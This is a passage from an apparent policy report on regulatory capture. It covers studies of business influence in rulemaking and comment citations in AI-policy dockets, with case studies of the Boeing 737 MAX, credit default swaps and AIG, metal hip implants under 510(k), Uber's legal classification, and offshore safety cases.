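Researchers in the United States have better written records, because agencies publish the proposed rule, the comments and the final rule. *A Bias Towards Business?* (Jason Webb Yackee and Susan Webb Yackee, 2006) uses these records to study more than 30 rules and almost 1,700 comments from 1994 to 2001. Business commenters influenced the content of final rules and other commenters did not. Business influence also grew with businesses' share of the commenters. Earlier studies had not found this bias.

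Lobbyists can also seek changes to an agency's draft regulation when the White House's Office of Management and Budget reviews it. *Influence and the Administrative Process* (Haeder and Yackee, 2015) examined more than 1,500 regulations that went through this review. Regulations that attracted lobbying were more likely to change. Change was also more likely when only business groups lobbied, but not when only public interest groups did. Haeder and Yackee expected lobbying to be most effective when different groups agreed, which is close to what Junk and Rasmussen found about united camps in Europe.

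Alexander Love compared agencies' citations of public comments with changes to the binding text of 854 federal rules issued from 2017 to 2023. According to Fan and Yao (2026), in *Who Gets Heeded?*, roughly two-thirds of the citations came with no responsive change. Agencies frequently cited comments that they went on to reject, especially those from well-resourced groups. As Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues (2026) summarise Love's explanation in *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation*, agencies are building a record they can defend in court while keeping control of the policy. Counting how often an agency mentions companies will therefore overestimate industry influence. About a third of the citations did come with a responsive change, but the summary does not identify whose comments those were.

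Fan and Yao studied individual obligations within rules, such as a deadline, an exemption or a duty to monitor emissions. A long rule contains hundreds of these, and an agency can rewrite one without changing the others. They used a language model to match 70,075 comments on 36 EPA rulemakings to the obligations the comments discussed, and checked its matches against their own blind readings. The EPA revised 69 per cent of the obligations that five or more commenters had addressed, and 51.5 per cent of the rest.

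Much of that gap may come from differences between rulemakings. A controversial proposal attracts many comments, and the agency may rewrite large parts of it for other reasons. When Fan and Yao compared obligations within the same rulemaking, the gap shrank and they could no longer distinguish it from chance. Most of the obligations that the EPA revised had attracted no comments. The agency revised 62 per cent of the obligations that at least one commenter opposed and 68 per cent of those that at least one supported, a difference that could easily be chance.

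Organisations seemed to get smaller changes than their reputation for influence suggests. Fan and Yao looked at 116 much-discussed obligations that the EPA had changed. Organisations made up most of the commenters on 87 per cent of the obligations with only editorial changes, and on 57 per cent of those with substantive changes. This is the shakiest of their results, because they had to guess from comment titles whether an organisation or an individual had written each comment, and "organisation" covers environmental charities as well as oil companies. They conclude that the inequality arises earlier, because few individuals have the time or knowledge to find the obligation that matters in a 200-page proposal.

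*DOCKET* (2026), which built a benchmark for AI tools that give feedback on proposed rules, comes closest to testing whether officials adopt commenters' actual words. It used a language model to classify what happened in 1,000 cases where a comment concerned a provision that the agency had changed or added.

| What the agency did | Share of cases |
| --- | --- |
| Adopted specific phrasing from the comment | 13.8% |
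| Addressed the concern in its own words | 15.8% |
| Wrote about the same topic, with no sign of influence | 35.0% |
| Rejected the suggestion | 35.4% |

Borrowing a commenter's phrasing in about one case in seven is quite frequent for an agency, since a phrase in a binding rule can decide who must comply. But the sample contains only provisions that changed, so the rate across all provisions that people comment on would be lower. The agency may also have got the phrase elsewhere, such as from an earlier meeting or another comment.

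These results can be reconciled with the Yackees' finding. Jason and Susan Yackee asked whether rules moved in the direction business wanted, whereas Fan and Yao asked whether particular comments coincided with particular edits. A company that settles the main points with officials before the proposal appears has little left to ask for except editorial changes. Holm and Goodwin (2025), in *Beyond Notice-and-Comment*, cite research that found extensive influence by organised groups both before and during the comment period. They also describe organisations' very long submissions as apparently meant for "packing the record" in case of a lawsuit, so some of these comments may be written mainly for a judge.

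### Who supplies the evidence on AI?

Tran and colleagues ran the most direct test so far of information capture in AI policy. They searched the Federal Register, the US government's official journal, for proposed rules and requests for information that were strongly related to AI and had led to a government response, such as a report or guidance. They found 40 such dockets at ten agencies. The dockets had received 13,698 comments, most of them shorter than two pages. After removing those short comments, form letters and supplementary attachments, the researchers were left with 2,664 comments. Businesses submitted 709 of these, more than any other group.

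They then used a language model to extract every source that a commenter cited, and sorted the sources into research articles, legal materials, government documents and websites. Because long comments contain more citations and some organisations commented repeatedly, their statistical model adjusts for comment length, organisation and docket. It estimates how many citations each type of commenter would include in comments of equal length. The last column below is the estimate for a business comment of average length multiplied by each group's ratio.

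| Commenter | Citations relative to business, at equal length | Estimated citations in a comment of average length |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Individual | 0.62 | 2.5 |
| Business | 1.00 | 4.0 |
| Trade association or coalition | 1.67 | 6.7 |
| Government body | 2.15 | 8.6 |
| Civil society organisation | 2.32 | 9.3 |
| University | 2.40 | 9.6 |

The differences among the four groups at the bottom of the table are too small to be sure of, but all four cited clearly more than businesses did. Businesses mostly cited websites. Universities cited research articles at about eight times the rate of businesses, and civil society groups at more than three times. Trade associations cited about as much research as businesses did but more than three times as many legal sources. Tran and colleagues suspect a division of labour, in which businesses describe their experience and their associations make the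 legal case.

They had expected companies to rely on their own work, as researchers had found among food companies commenting on public health. About half of the business comments included a self-citation, but this share was no higher than for other groups. Of the 779 commenters with citations that could be checked, 38 accounted for 55 per cent of all self-citations. Those 38 included 13 civil society organisations and 10 businesses. When citing research, universities cited their own work most often, in 40 per cent of cases, compared with about 16 per cent for businesses. Companies' self-citations were more often to preprints, which have not been peer reviewed, but this finding is based on only 117 citations. Across all groups, 42 per cent of citations to research were to preprints, which is normal in a field where researchers publish that way first.

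If AI companies were using their public comments for information capture as Wagner describes it, their comments should have contained more technical references than anyone else's, but they contained fewer. Officials reading these dockets got more research per page from people who do not sell AI, so the companies did not control the evidence on file. Tran and colleagues conclude that public comments alone are a weak means of information capture.

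That conclusion is sound as far as it goes, but several features of the design favour it. Wagner was worried about volume, and comparing texts at equal length removes differences in volume. The researchers also left out appended reports and other attachments, where a company would put most of its technical material if it wanted to overwhelm readers. Citations are a poor measure of what a company knows. A developer describing its own internal test results doesn't need to cite anyone, and officials have no other source to compare them with. The website category is hard to interpret because it includes companies' technical reports along with blog posts and news articles.

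Public comment files miss contact that happens outside the docket. Much of the contact over the EPA's toxic air rules, for example, took place before the agency published a proposal. Tran and colleagues acknowledge that AI companies have an enormous advantage through lobbying, the media and testimony to Congress. Studies of AI lobbying based on interviews and news reports capture some of this activity. A company that can call an official has less reason to put its best evidence in a public comment, where competitors can read it, so thin business comments might even be a sign of good access.

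Finally, Tran and colleagues measured what commenters supplied, not what officials did with it. In a survey they cite, 115 former EPA regulators valued comments with data and technical recommendations. If officials working on AI share that preference, university and civil society comments should have done well in these 40 dockets. Nobody has yet checked, and many of the dockets have not produced a rule to check against.

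### What it would take to prove capture

In *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, Carpenter and Moss describe what they call the gold standard for diagnosing capture. A researcher must first offer a "defeasible" model of the public interest, meaning one specific enough that someone could show it to be wrong. The researcher must then show that policy shifted away from that interest and towards the industry's. Finally, the researcher must give evidence that the industry acted intentionally to bring about the shift, and did so effectively enough to have plausibly caused an appreciable part of it.

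Motive alone does not prove capture. Carpenter's chapter in the book, *Detecting and Measuring Capture*, lists other reasons why decisions may match an industry's wishes. Officials may be representing a legitimate interest, they may sensibly give weight to certain features of the firms, or the industry and the public may want the same thing. Carpenter and Moss think the Civil Aeronautics Board's exclusion of new airlines, which Stigler also cited, comes closest to meeting the standard. A senior Justice Department lawyer told a Senate hearing in 1975 that agencies of this kind had generally used their discretion in favour of the companies they regulated. Even in this case, Carpenter and Moss consider proof that the airlines caused the exclusion hard to find.

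None of the lobbying studies meets this standard, and most were not designed to. Boräng and Naurin compared officials and lobbyists at one point in a debate, so they cannot show that policy shifted. Junk and Rasmussen identified who won but did not measure whether the public lost. Fan and Yao measured changes in the text, but not whether they made the rule better or worse for the public. Tran and colleagues did not observe any decisions.

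The Yackees' study and Klüver and Mahoney's method come closer, because both track movement towards a particular group. To turn either into a test of capture, a researcher would have to add a standard for the public interest. Courts use one when they ask whether an agency has followed the legislature's intent. Beyond that, Carpenter notes in ProMarket, there is no agreed set of measurements or warning signs for capture. The courts' standard is easiest to apply where a statute is specific, as the Clean Air Act is about toxic pollutants. A researcher could take the rules Wagner, Barnes and Peters studied and check which changes left a limit looser than the statute allows.

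That would still not establish intent, which public files rarely show. Evidence of intent is more likely to turn up in private remarks, such as those Frausing heard at the working group's meetings, or in internal emails released by court order. Her notes record intention and action but not how the final text of MiCA came about, and studies that compare texts have the reverse problem. A convincing case would need both kinds of evidence about the same rule.

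## When a familiar category hid a new hazard

Boeing presented new flight software on the 737 MAX to regulators as an addition to a system they already knew. Two of the aircraft crashed, in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. The inquiries into the aircraft produced both private messages and official files about the same decisions. Credit default swaps and all-metal hip implants also reached the market under familiar descriptions that left out the feature that later caused harm. Boeing's staff hid facts from some of the officials who needed them, but the swap dealers relied on a legal argument that many lawyers sincerely accepted, and Congress later passed a law in their favor. The hip makers used a category that Congress had created.

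### MCAS and the 737 MAX

In 2011 Airbus was about to sell a more fuel-efficient rival to the 737. Boeing decided to put larger engines on the 737 because it did not think it had time to design a new aircraft. The plane sat too low for the new engines, so Boeing mounted them further forward and higher up. According to *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), a report by the Democratic staff of the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure, this changed how the aircraft behaved at a high angle of attack, the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. In one steep test turn at high speed, the pilot's controls did not resist as smoothly as Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) rules required.

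Boeing's remedy was the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System, or MCAS. The software read a sensor near the aircraft's nose and, if the angle of attack was too high, pushed the nose down by moving the horizontal stabiliser (the small wing at the tail). The 737 already had a Speed Trim System, which automatically moves the same stabiliser to keep the aircraft's handling steady as its speed changes.

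In May 2013 a group of Boeing employees met to discuss what to call the new software. According to an entry in the company's tracking database, "every new buzzword" cost Boeing and the airlines money through changed manuals and training. The minutes recorded a concern that calling MCAS a new function could bring "greater certification and training impact". The group decided to use the name only inside the company and to describe MCAS to outsiders as an addition to Speed Trim. They checked the plan with a colleague whom the FAA had authorised to do certification work on its behalf, and who agreed.

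The description was technically accurate, because MCAS was part of the speed trim system. Boeing told the committee in 2020 that its staff had repeatedly disclosed MCAS to the FAA by name and had called it new. The committee accepted that Boeing had given the FAA this information but objected to how Boeing had presented it. The Transportation Department's inspector general found that Boeing had presented MCAS as a modification that would activate only in limited conditions, and that FAA engineers therefore did not review it in detail.

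When an aircraft has an unusual feature, the FAA can write an "issue paper" setting out what the manufacturer must show. It wrote 88 for the 737 MAX, but none about the MCAS software. An international panel of aviation authorities concluded that FAA staff would probably have required one if they had fully understood MCAS, since Boeing was using the stabiliser for a new purpose. The panel thought the paper would probably have revealed that the stabiliser could overpower the elevator, the hinged surface pilots use to raise the nose.

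Boeing had a closer comparison in the Air Force's KC-46 refuelling tanker, which it had already fitted with a version of MCAS. The two versions differed in ways that an engineer comparing them would have noticed.

| | KC-46 tanker | 737 MAX as certified |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Angle-of-attack sensors in use | At least two | One at a time |
| Stabiliser movements | One per activation | Repeated |
| Power to push the nose down | Limited | Up to 2.5 degrees at a time |
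| How the pilot could stop it | Pull back on the controls | Carry out a separate emergency procedure |

Some Boeing engineers saw the danger. One asked in December 2015 whether a single faulty sensor could mislead MCAS. When another raised a similar question the following June, a colleague wrongly replied that the software would shut down at once. In a 2012 simulator session, a test pilot took more than ten seconds to respond when MCAS activated unexpectedly, and judged the result "catastrophic". Boeing recorded this finding in successive versions of an internal document but never gave it to the FAA, because no rule specifically required it to.

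### What the training officials did not know

A separate part of the FAA, the Aircraft Evaluation Group, decides how much training pilots need to move from one version of an aircraft to the next. Boeing wanted no more than "Level B" training, which a pilot could complete in a few hours on a tablet. Stricter training might have required simulator sessions, at much greater cost to the airlines. One of Boeing's technical pilots joked in 2014 that if the company lost Level B, people would blame him for costing Boeing "tens of millions of dollars".

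Boeing told the training group in June 2015 that MCAS could activate only in a sharp, high-speed turn that airline passengers should never experience. In March 2016 the company redesigned the software to work at nearly all flying speeds and raised the maximum movement of the stabiliser from 0.6 to 2.5 degrees. About three hours after senior managers approved the change, Mark Forkner, Boeing's chief technical pilot for the 737, asked the FAA for permission to leave MCAS out of the pilots' manual. The FAA agreed. The committee could not establish whether Forkner knew about the redesign when he made the request.

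Boeing later admitted that two of its technical pilots learned in November 2016 that MCAS worked over a wider speed range than they had told regulators. One told the other that he had "basically lied to the regulators (unknowingly)", according to the statement of facts attached to the company's 2021 agreement with the Justice Department. They did not correct the mistake. A week later Boeing sent the training group edits to the group's draft report, including one that deleted MCAS because, Boeing said, it worked outside normal flight. The group published the report in July 2017 with Level B training and no mention of the software. Boeing had told the FAA staff who judged airworthiness about the wider speed range, but not the staff who set the training.

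On 29 October 2018 a faulty sensor on Lion Air flight 610 caused MCAS to push the nose down more than 20 times, while the pilots tried to counter a system their manuals had not mentioned. All 189 people on board died. Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 crashed in a similar way on 10 March 2019, killing 157.

The training group would probably have decided differently with the right information. According to the facts Boeing admitted, the two pilots withheld it because they feared a different decision. But the FAA's airworthiness staff already had part of the information and did not pass it on. By November 2016 the FAA had delegated 79 of the 91 certification plans for the aircraft to Boeing, which left fewer FAA staff in a position to notice a gap.

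After the Lion Air crash, the whole FAA knew about MCAS and its range. An agency analysis that December estimated that about 15 more fatal crashes could occur over the life of the fleet if the software was not fixed. The FAA let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on a fix, and grounded it three days after the second crash. A draft FAA review completed between the crashes found gaps in what Boeing had supplied but no breach of the rules. The FAA's knowledge of MCAS did not prevent the second crash, though better information before 2017 might have prevented the first.

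### How the criminal case ended

In January 2021, Boeing accepted responsibility for conspiring to defraud the United States. It agreed to pay about $2.5 billion, most of it compensation to airlines, under a deferred prosecution agreement, in which prosecutors suspend a charge while the company meets certain conditions. A jury acquitted Forkner of fraud in March 2022, after his lawyers argued that Boeing's engineers had withheld information from him and that prosecutors had made him a scapegoat. The verdict is a reason for caution about how much Forkner concealed, but it does not change what Boeing admitted. In October 2022, the judge in Boeing's case ruled that the conspiracy had directly and proximately harmed the victims' relatives, according to the Justice Department.

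In 2024 the department said that Boeing had broken the agreement by failing to run a proper programme to prevent fraud. Boeing agreed to plead guilty, but the judge, Reed O'Connor, rejected the plea deal. In 2025 the department instead promised not to prosecute in return for $1.1 billion in fines, compensation and spending on safety. O'Connor dismissed the charge that November. Insurance Journal (2026) reports that he thought the deal did not secure the accountability needed to protect passengers, but believed he had no authority to refuse it.

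The victims' families appealed. In March 2026 the Fifth Circuit held in *In re Naoise Connolly Ryan* (2026) that prosecutors had not violated the families' rights and that the court had no jurisdiction to review the dismissal itself. *5th Circ. Won't Rehear DOJ's Dropped Boeing Criminal Case* (Curley, 2026) reports that the court refused to rehear the case in May. Boeing has therefore paid heavily and admitted the facts without being convicted.

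### Credit default swaps as "not insurance"

A credit default swap is a contract in which one party pays a regular fee and the other promises to pay if a particular borrower defaults. Suppose a bank owns $10 million of a company's bonds and pays a seller 1 per cent a year, or $100,000, for five years of protection. If the company keeps up its payments, the seller earns $500,000. If it defaults and its bonds fall to 40 cents in the dollar, the seller pays the bank $6 million to cover the loss. A hedge fund that owns none of the bonds can buy the same contract and collect the same $6 million if the company defaults.

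Many of these contracts also required the seller to hand over collateral if the bonds lost value, even if nobody had defaulted. This requirement turned out to be the dangerous one. If the bonds in the example fell to 80 cents on the dollar, the bank might demand $2 million. A seller with 100 such contracts would earn $10 million a year in fees but could suddenly need $200 million in cash.

The swap resembles insurance, and the law firm Robins Kaplan (2009) called it "insurance-like" in a guide for clients. The trade magazine article *Laying down the ground rules* observed that the market's terms "protection buyers" and "protection sellers" also suggested insurance. But an insurer needs a licence, must set aside reserves for future claims and faces limits on the risks it can take. Banks and securities dealers may not write insurance, so GlobalCapital's *Dealers Ready Rebuff To Insurers' Derivatives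 Ruling* called the swap's classification critical to them.

The International Swaps and Derivatives Association (ISDA), the dealers' trade association, asked the English barrister Robin Potts for an opinion. In 1997 Potts concluded that credit default swaps were not insurance, because the seller had to pay whether or not the buyer had lost anything, and the buyer needed no financial stake in the bonds. This argument is strong in the case of the hedge fund in the example.

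The argument that swaps are not insurance is weaker for the bank, which bought the swap to cover a loss it might suffer. Juurikkala (2011), in *Credit Default Swaps and Insurance*, argues that buyers often use swaps this way, and that insurance need not cover an actual loss. Life insurance, for example, pays an agreed sum without proof of what the death cost. The label also affected what the parties had to tell each other. Smith, in *The legal nature of credit default swaps*, notes that under English law a duty of utmost good faith applies in full to insurance and only weakly, or not at all, to other contracts. A buyer of insurance had to volunteer what it knew about the risk, while a bank buying a swap on mortgage securities could generally keep its doubts to itself.

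### New York's answer and the federal law

New York's insurance department reached the same conclusion as Potts in June 2000, when someone asked whether a swap was insurance if it paid out even when the buyer had not suffered a loss. The department's lawyers said it was not. Eric Dinallo, who later ran the department, told a House committee in November 2008 that this was a "very carefully crafted question". The lawyers answered it correctly, but the person asking had chosen the facts and left out swaps whose buyers owned the bonds. The market treated the answer as if it covered every swap.

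If a swap is not insurance because the buyer need not have anything at stake, it starts to look like a bet, and many states restricted betting on prices. In December 2000, Congress passed the Commodity Futures Modernization Act, which overrode state gambling laws for most privately traded derivatives. The act also left the CFTC no power over most swaps between large institutions, and the SEC little more than its powers against fraud.

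Congress had heard the opposite case. In 1998 CFTC chair Brooksley Born published questions about whether privately traded derivatives needed more oversight. The heads of the Treasury, the Federal Reserve and the SEC publicly opposed her, and Congress temporarily barred her agency from acting. In January 2009 the lawyers Miller and Broughel, in *Credit Default Swaps*, described the contracts as "almost completely unregulated". A court or a later official could have rejected the interpretations that Potts and the New York lawyers had offered. Once Congress had acted, even an official who thought those interpretations were wrong had little power to change anything. Crypto firms wanted the same certainty when they asked Congress to write their preferred classification into law.

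### AIG in 2008

American International Group (AIG) was one of the world's largest insurers, but it sold its swaps through a separate unit, AIG Financial Products, which was not an insurance company. By the end of 2007 the unit had sold protection on more than $500 billion of debt. About $78 billion of that was for bundles of securities, many of them backed by risky home loans. AIG's models showed almost no chance that it would have to pay, because other investors would absorb the first losses on each bundle, and the unit held very little in reserve. It stopped insuring new bundles of risky mortgages around the start of 2006 but kept its existing swaps.

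The models estimated losses from default, but AIG ran out of cash because of the collateral clauses. Goldman Sachs asked for $1.8 billion in collateral in July 2007, when the prices of the bundles began to fall, and other banks followed. AIG had posted nearly $20 billion by the end of August 2008. On 15 September the rating agencies downgraded the company, which entitled the banks to billions more. The Federal Reserve lent AIG $85 billion the next day, and the government's total commitment eventually reached $182 billion. Taxpayers got the money back with a profit, but repayment was uncertain in 2008.

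An insurance regulator looking at the swaps would have asked how much AIG had set aside for claims and how many could fall due at once. New York's superintendent had no power to ask this of a business that was not an insurer. The Office of Thrift Supervision could examine the whole group because AIG owned a small savings bank, and the agency's examiners knew about the swaps. Its acting director admitted in 2009 that the agency had not foreseen how dangerous such a concentration of swaps could become.

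More information alone might not have been enough. The agency that could see the contracts misjudged them, and the agencies that specialised in insurance and derivatives had no authority to demand reserves or collateral. Still, no agency had full information on who had sold protection to whom, and one that had seen AIG's share of the market might have worried sooner.

Classifying the swaps as insurance would not have guaranteed a better result either. Ambac and MBIA, two licensed bond insurers, guaranteed similar bundles of mortgage securities and also suffered large losses, and Ambac's parent company went bankrupt in 2010. AIG's life insurers, which state officials did supervise, lost about $20 billion after they lent out securities and invested the cash they received in mortgage bonds. The insurance label would have given officials the authority to ask questions about the swaps, but some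 officials who had that authority elsewhere did not use it well.

New York announced in September 2008 that it would start treating some swaps as insurance, then suspended the plan while the federal government worked on national rules. The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 gave the two federal agencies power to regulate swaps, including by requiring collateral, and barred states from regulating them as insurance. Swaps therefore kept the classification ISDA had sought in 1997 but lost the freedom from regulation that had come with it.

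### Hip implants and substantial equivalence

Under US law, a new medical device can be judged by comparison with an older one. In 1976 Congress gave the FDA general power to review devices before sale. Devices already on the market could stay, and a new one could join them if its maker showed that it was "substantially equivalent" to an existing device, called a predicate. This process, called 510(k) after a section of the law, suits small changes, such as a new handle on a surgical clamp, and stops the makers of older clamps from keeping out competitors.

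The process does not test whether the older device, called the predicate, was safe or effective. *The 510(k) Ancestry of a Metal-on-Metal Hip Implant* (2013), an article in the *New England Journal of Medicine*, explains that many predicates were never assessed for safety and effectiveness. Clearance means only that the FDA considers the new device at least as safe and effective as the old one. A device recalled by its maker can still be a predicate unless the FDA formally removed it from the market or a court condemned it. The Supreme Court noted in 1996 that the FDA spent an average of about 20 hours on a 510(k) review, compared with 1,200 hours on a full review.

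In an artificial hip, a ball attached to the thigh bone turns inside a cup in the pelvis. In most designs the ball is metal or ceramic and the cup has a plastic lining, which wears out. Manufacturers promoted all-metal joints for younger, more active patients because metal wears more slowly and allows a larger ball that is less likely to slip out. But metal rubbing on metal sheds tiny particles of cobalt and chromium, which in some patients destroy the muscle and bone around the joint.

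All-metal hips already existed in 1976, although surgeons had largely abandoned early models such as the McKee-Farrar. The FDA put all-metal hips in its highest risk class, which should have meant a full review with clinical evidence. But the 1976 law let such devices keep using the 510(k) process until the agency issued an order requiring full applications, which it did not do for decades.

DePuy, a Johnson & Johnson subsidiary, used this route for its ASR hip implant. The FDA's recall record, *Class 2 Device Recall DePuy ASR 300 Acetabular Implant, 58 mm* (2010), lists three clearances, whose numbers date the applications to 2004, 2007 and 2008. The FDA granted the last in July 2008. *The 510(k) Ancestry of a Metal-on-Metal Hip Implant* traces the predicates of the ASR XL version, and their predicates in turn, back to products on sale before the 1976 law. The family tree contains 95 devices.

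A chain this long can conceal a large change. If reviewers consider a 5 per cent increase in metal wear too small to matter, and each new hip sheds 5 per cent more metal than its predicate, then after ten generations the newest hip sheds 63 per cent more than the original (1.05¹⁰ ≈ 1.63), although every comparison was fair. A company can also claim equivalence to parts of different devices, so it may combine one product's cup with another's ball when no patient has ever had the two together. The ASR paired a one-piece cobalt-chrome cup with a metal head and a metal sleeve, according to the International Consortium of Investigative Journalists' device database. The sleeve added another joint that could shed metal.

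Because the legal test was similarity, reviewers often received no patient data. For example, the FDA (2004) clearance file for Biomet's similar range of hip implants describes the technology as similar or identical to the predicate devices and lists "None provided" under both clinical and non-clinical testing.

DePuy's hip also allows a rough comparison of two FDA review standards. The company wanted to sell the same cup in the United States for hip resurfacing, in which the surgeon caps the patient's own thigh bone instead of replacing its head. For this use, the FDA required a full application with clinical data. It told DePuy in August 2009 that the data did not justify approval, as The New York Times reported in 2012. The hip replacement with the same cup, which had needed only a predicate, stayed on the American market for another year.

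DePuy recalled the ASR hip worldwide in August 2010, after British figures showed that about one patient in eight needed another operation within five years. About 93,000 people had received one. Johnson & Johnson agreed in 2013 to pay roughly $2.5 billion to settle some 8,000 American claims. Patients' lawyers produced internal documents suggesting that DePuy had known of the problems well before the recall, so concealment may have prolonged the harm. But concealment does not explain the clearances, because DePuy could get them by truthfully saying that its hip resembled others.

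### Better data and the power to use it

Data on patient outcomes did help in countries that collected it. Australia's national joint replacement registry found early that patients with the ASR had an unusually high rate of repeat operations, and DePuy withdrew the hip there in December 2009, eight months before the worldwide recall. The United States had no comparable national registry. Medtech Insight's *Researchers Push FDA To Raise Standards For Metal-On-Metal Hips* reports that registries abroad found far more repeat surgery with all-metal hips than doctors had expected.

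For the original clearances, though, better information would not have been enough without a different legal test. Officials knew in general terms what could go wrong. When manufacturers asked the FDA in 2005 to move all-metal hips into a lower risk class, they listed wear, bone loss and sensitivity to metal among the known complications, and argued that labelling and manufacturing standards could control them. The FDA did not make the change. But a reviewer who was worried about metal particles still had to compare the new hip with an older metal hip that had the same problem. The FDA could ask for clinical data in a 510(k) review, and might have done so more often if it had been more sceptical.

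The surest remedy was to require full applications for all-metal hip replacements, which the FDA had put off doing since the 1970s. It proposed the requirement in January 2013, the month the journal article appeared, and issued it in 2016. Manufacturers stopped selling the devices in the United States. The 510(k) process remained in place, even though a committee of the Institute of Medicine, which advises the US government on health, had recommended in 2011 that Congress replace it. Most AI-based medical software that the FDA has allowed on the market has come through the same process.

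## When regulators rejected or tested the firm's description

Uber called itself a technology company, but officials in Europe and California decided that it was in the transport business. Like Boeing's account of MCAS, Uber's description was accurate but incomplete. The app did connect drivers with passengers, but taxi drivers and their allies pointed out what else the company did, and the officials had the power to act on it. Britain's offshore oil regulator went further and required companies to argue in writing that their platforms were safe before operating them. The Ministry of Defence relied on the same kind of document for the Royal Air Force's Nimrod aircraft, with fatal results.

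### Uber at the EU's highest court

In October 2014 Elite Taxi, a Barcelona taxi drivers' association, sued Uber's Spanish subsidiary for unfair competition. Every taxi in Barcelona needs a licence, and neither Uber nor its drivers, who used their own cars, had one. According to Durri, a labour law researcher, Uber argued that its app was only a technical platform and therefore an "information society service", the EU's term for a paid service supplied electronically and at a distance at a customer's request.

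The term mattered because an EU country generally may not restrict such services from another EU country, and Uber ran its service from the Netherlands. Spain could have made an exception on grounds such as public safety, but it would normally have had to ask the Dutch authorities to act first and then notify the Commission. Transport services had no such protection. The Spanish judge thought the need for a licence depended on the classification and asked the EU's Court of Justice to settle it.

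In *Asociación Profesional Élite Taxi v Uber Systems Spain SL* (2017), the Court of Justice of the European Union accepted part of Uber's argument, agreeing that a service that merely connects a driver with a passenger is in principle separate from the journey and would count as an information society service. But Uber also selected the drivers, who would not have carried passengers without the app. Uber set at least the maximum fare, collected the money before paying the driver, and could exclude drivers because of their cars or conduct. The Court held that Uber had "decisive influence" over the rides and that the app was part of a larger service that was mainly transport.

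Like the Howey test for securities, this approach classifies a company by what it does, not what it calls itself. The Court did not reclassify every platform this way. It later held that Airbnb, and a Romanian app that passed bookings to licensed taxi drivers, were information society services because they had less control over what their users sold.

The ruling imposed no duties on Uber. The EU had no common rules for this kind of transport, so each country could write its own. Delano's *Uber transport service can be regulated* called the judgment a blow to the company's plans to let anyone with a car carry passengers. Uber had already suspended that service in Spain at the end of 2014, after a judge ordered it to stop, and had returned in 2016 with licensed drivers. The judgment removed the argument Uber might have used to bring back the suspended service.

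### California's new category

The California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC), which regulates limousines and other hired cars, had reached a similar view four years earlier. Its staff had ordered Uber, Lyft and SideCar to stop operating and issued $20,000 citations. The companies then signed agreements that let them continue while the commission wrote rules. The commission took written comments from taxi companies, drivers' groups, insurers, the highway patrol, San Francisco's airport and transport agency, and disability advocates. It also held a two-day workshop where these groups could argue with the companies.

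Uber relied on telecommunications law. Federal law regulates "information services" lightly, and a recent California statute barred the California Public Utilities Commission from regulating services that run over the internet. The commissioners replied in *Decision Adopting Rules and Regulations to Protect Public Safety* (2013) that they were regulating the ride, not the app. They wrote that Uber did essentially the same job as a limousine company's dispatch office.

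Uber then compared itself to Google PowerMeter, a tool that showed households how much electricity they used. It argued that writing an app did not make it a transport company, just as making PowerMeter had not made Google an energy company. The commissioners answered that Google took no money from PowerMeter's users, whereas Uber collected the fare and kept a share. They conceded that the comparison might have worked if Uber had only shown customers a map of available cars. The commissioners' own comparison, to the $500 million Google had paid for running illegal pharmacy advertisements, was weaker. It suggests that a platform can be responsible for what it promotes, but not that this responsibility makes it a carrier.

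Lyft and SideCar argued that their passengers' payments were voluntary. The commission cited its 1965 decision that the owner of a skating arena needed permission to drive customers there, even for free, because the rides would bring him business.

The commissioners also found a danger that Uber's description concealed. If a limousine driver crashed on a trip booked through Uber, the limousine's insurer might refuse to pay because the driver had charged by Uber's method instead of the state's rules. Uber might also refuse, because it was only an app and the driver already had insurance, and the injured passenger could be left with nothing. The commission gave Uber 30 days to prove that it had at least $1 million of cover per incident.

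The new companies did not fit the usual idea of a taxi or a limousine, so the commission used its general powers to create the "transportation network company", as it had created a special category in 1997 for firms that carry children. The company needs a permit, but its drivers do not. The table compares the 2013 rules with the kinds of protection that regulators provided for taxis and limousines, according to San Francisco's transport agency.

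| Protection listed by the city agency | Rule for network companies |
| --- | --- |
| Criminal background checks | The company checks each driver |
| Drug and alcohol tests | No tests, but the company must suspend a driver after a complaint |
| Alerts about new driving offences | The company must join the state's alert system |
| Driver training | The company designs its own course and files it with the commission |
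| Limits on a vehicle's age and mileage | None |
| Routine professional inspections | A yearly 19-point check by the company or a licensed garage |
| Rules on transparent pricing | None |

These duties were lighter than those for taxis, which may explain why Uber's *CPUC Proposed Decision Paves Path Forward* welcomed the draft even though the regulator had rejected the company's description of itself. Some of the difference is defensible, since an app that records the driver, route and fare serves some of the same purposes as taxi rules. Even so, Uber gained secure legal status and kept control of its prices.

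In return, companies had to report to the commission every year on accidents, complaints against drivers, and the rides drivers accepted and refused in each postcode. A senior manager had to swear, under penalty of perjury, that each report was accurate and left out nothing important. Commission staff could also inspect the companies' records.

The CPUC's *Modified Presiding Officer's Decision Finding Rasier-CA, LLC, in Contempt* (2016) held that Uber's subsidiary had failed to follow the 2013 decision and that its licence should be suspended. Uber paid a $7.6 million fine and continued to operate. In December 2020 a judge at the commission fined Uber $59 million for refusing to hand over details of sexual assaults. Uber said it was protecting victims. Uber and the commission settled for about $9 million.

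It is harder to say whether passengers became safer. The commission had data that could help answer the question, but until March 2020 it presumed that companies' reports were confidential, according to *Plaintiffs' Request for Judicial Notice in Support of Plaintiffs' Motion to Compel*, a court filing in a case against Uber. For more than six years, outside researchers could not readily check the safety claims of either the company or the commission.

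### Safety cases after Piper Alpha

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. The firm writes the safety case, but the regulator decides whether to accept it. AI developers have borrowed the term.

Britain's offshore industry adopted safety cases after the Piper Alpha oil platform exploded in the North Sea on 6 July 1988, killing 167 people. Workers had restarted a pump that was under maintenance, and leaking fuel caught fire. Until then the Department of Energy had enforced detailed rules. *What Difference has the Cullen Report made*, by Acheampong, Phimister and Kemp, argues that these rules encouraged companies to comply with the text and gave them little incentive to examine the dangers of each platform. An official committee had recommended in 1980 that the department keep responsibility for offshore safety.

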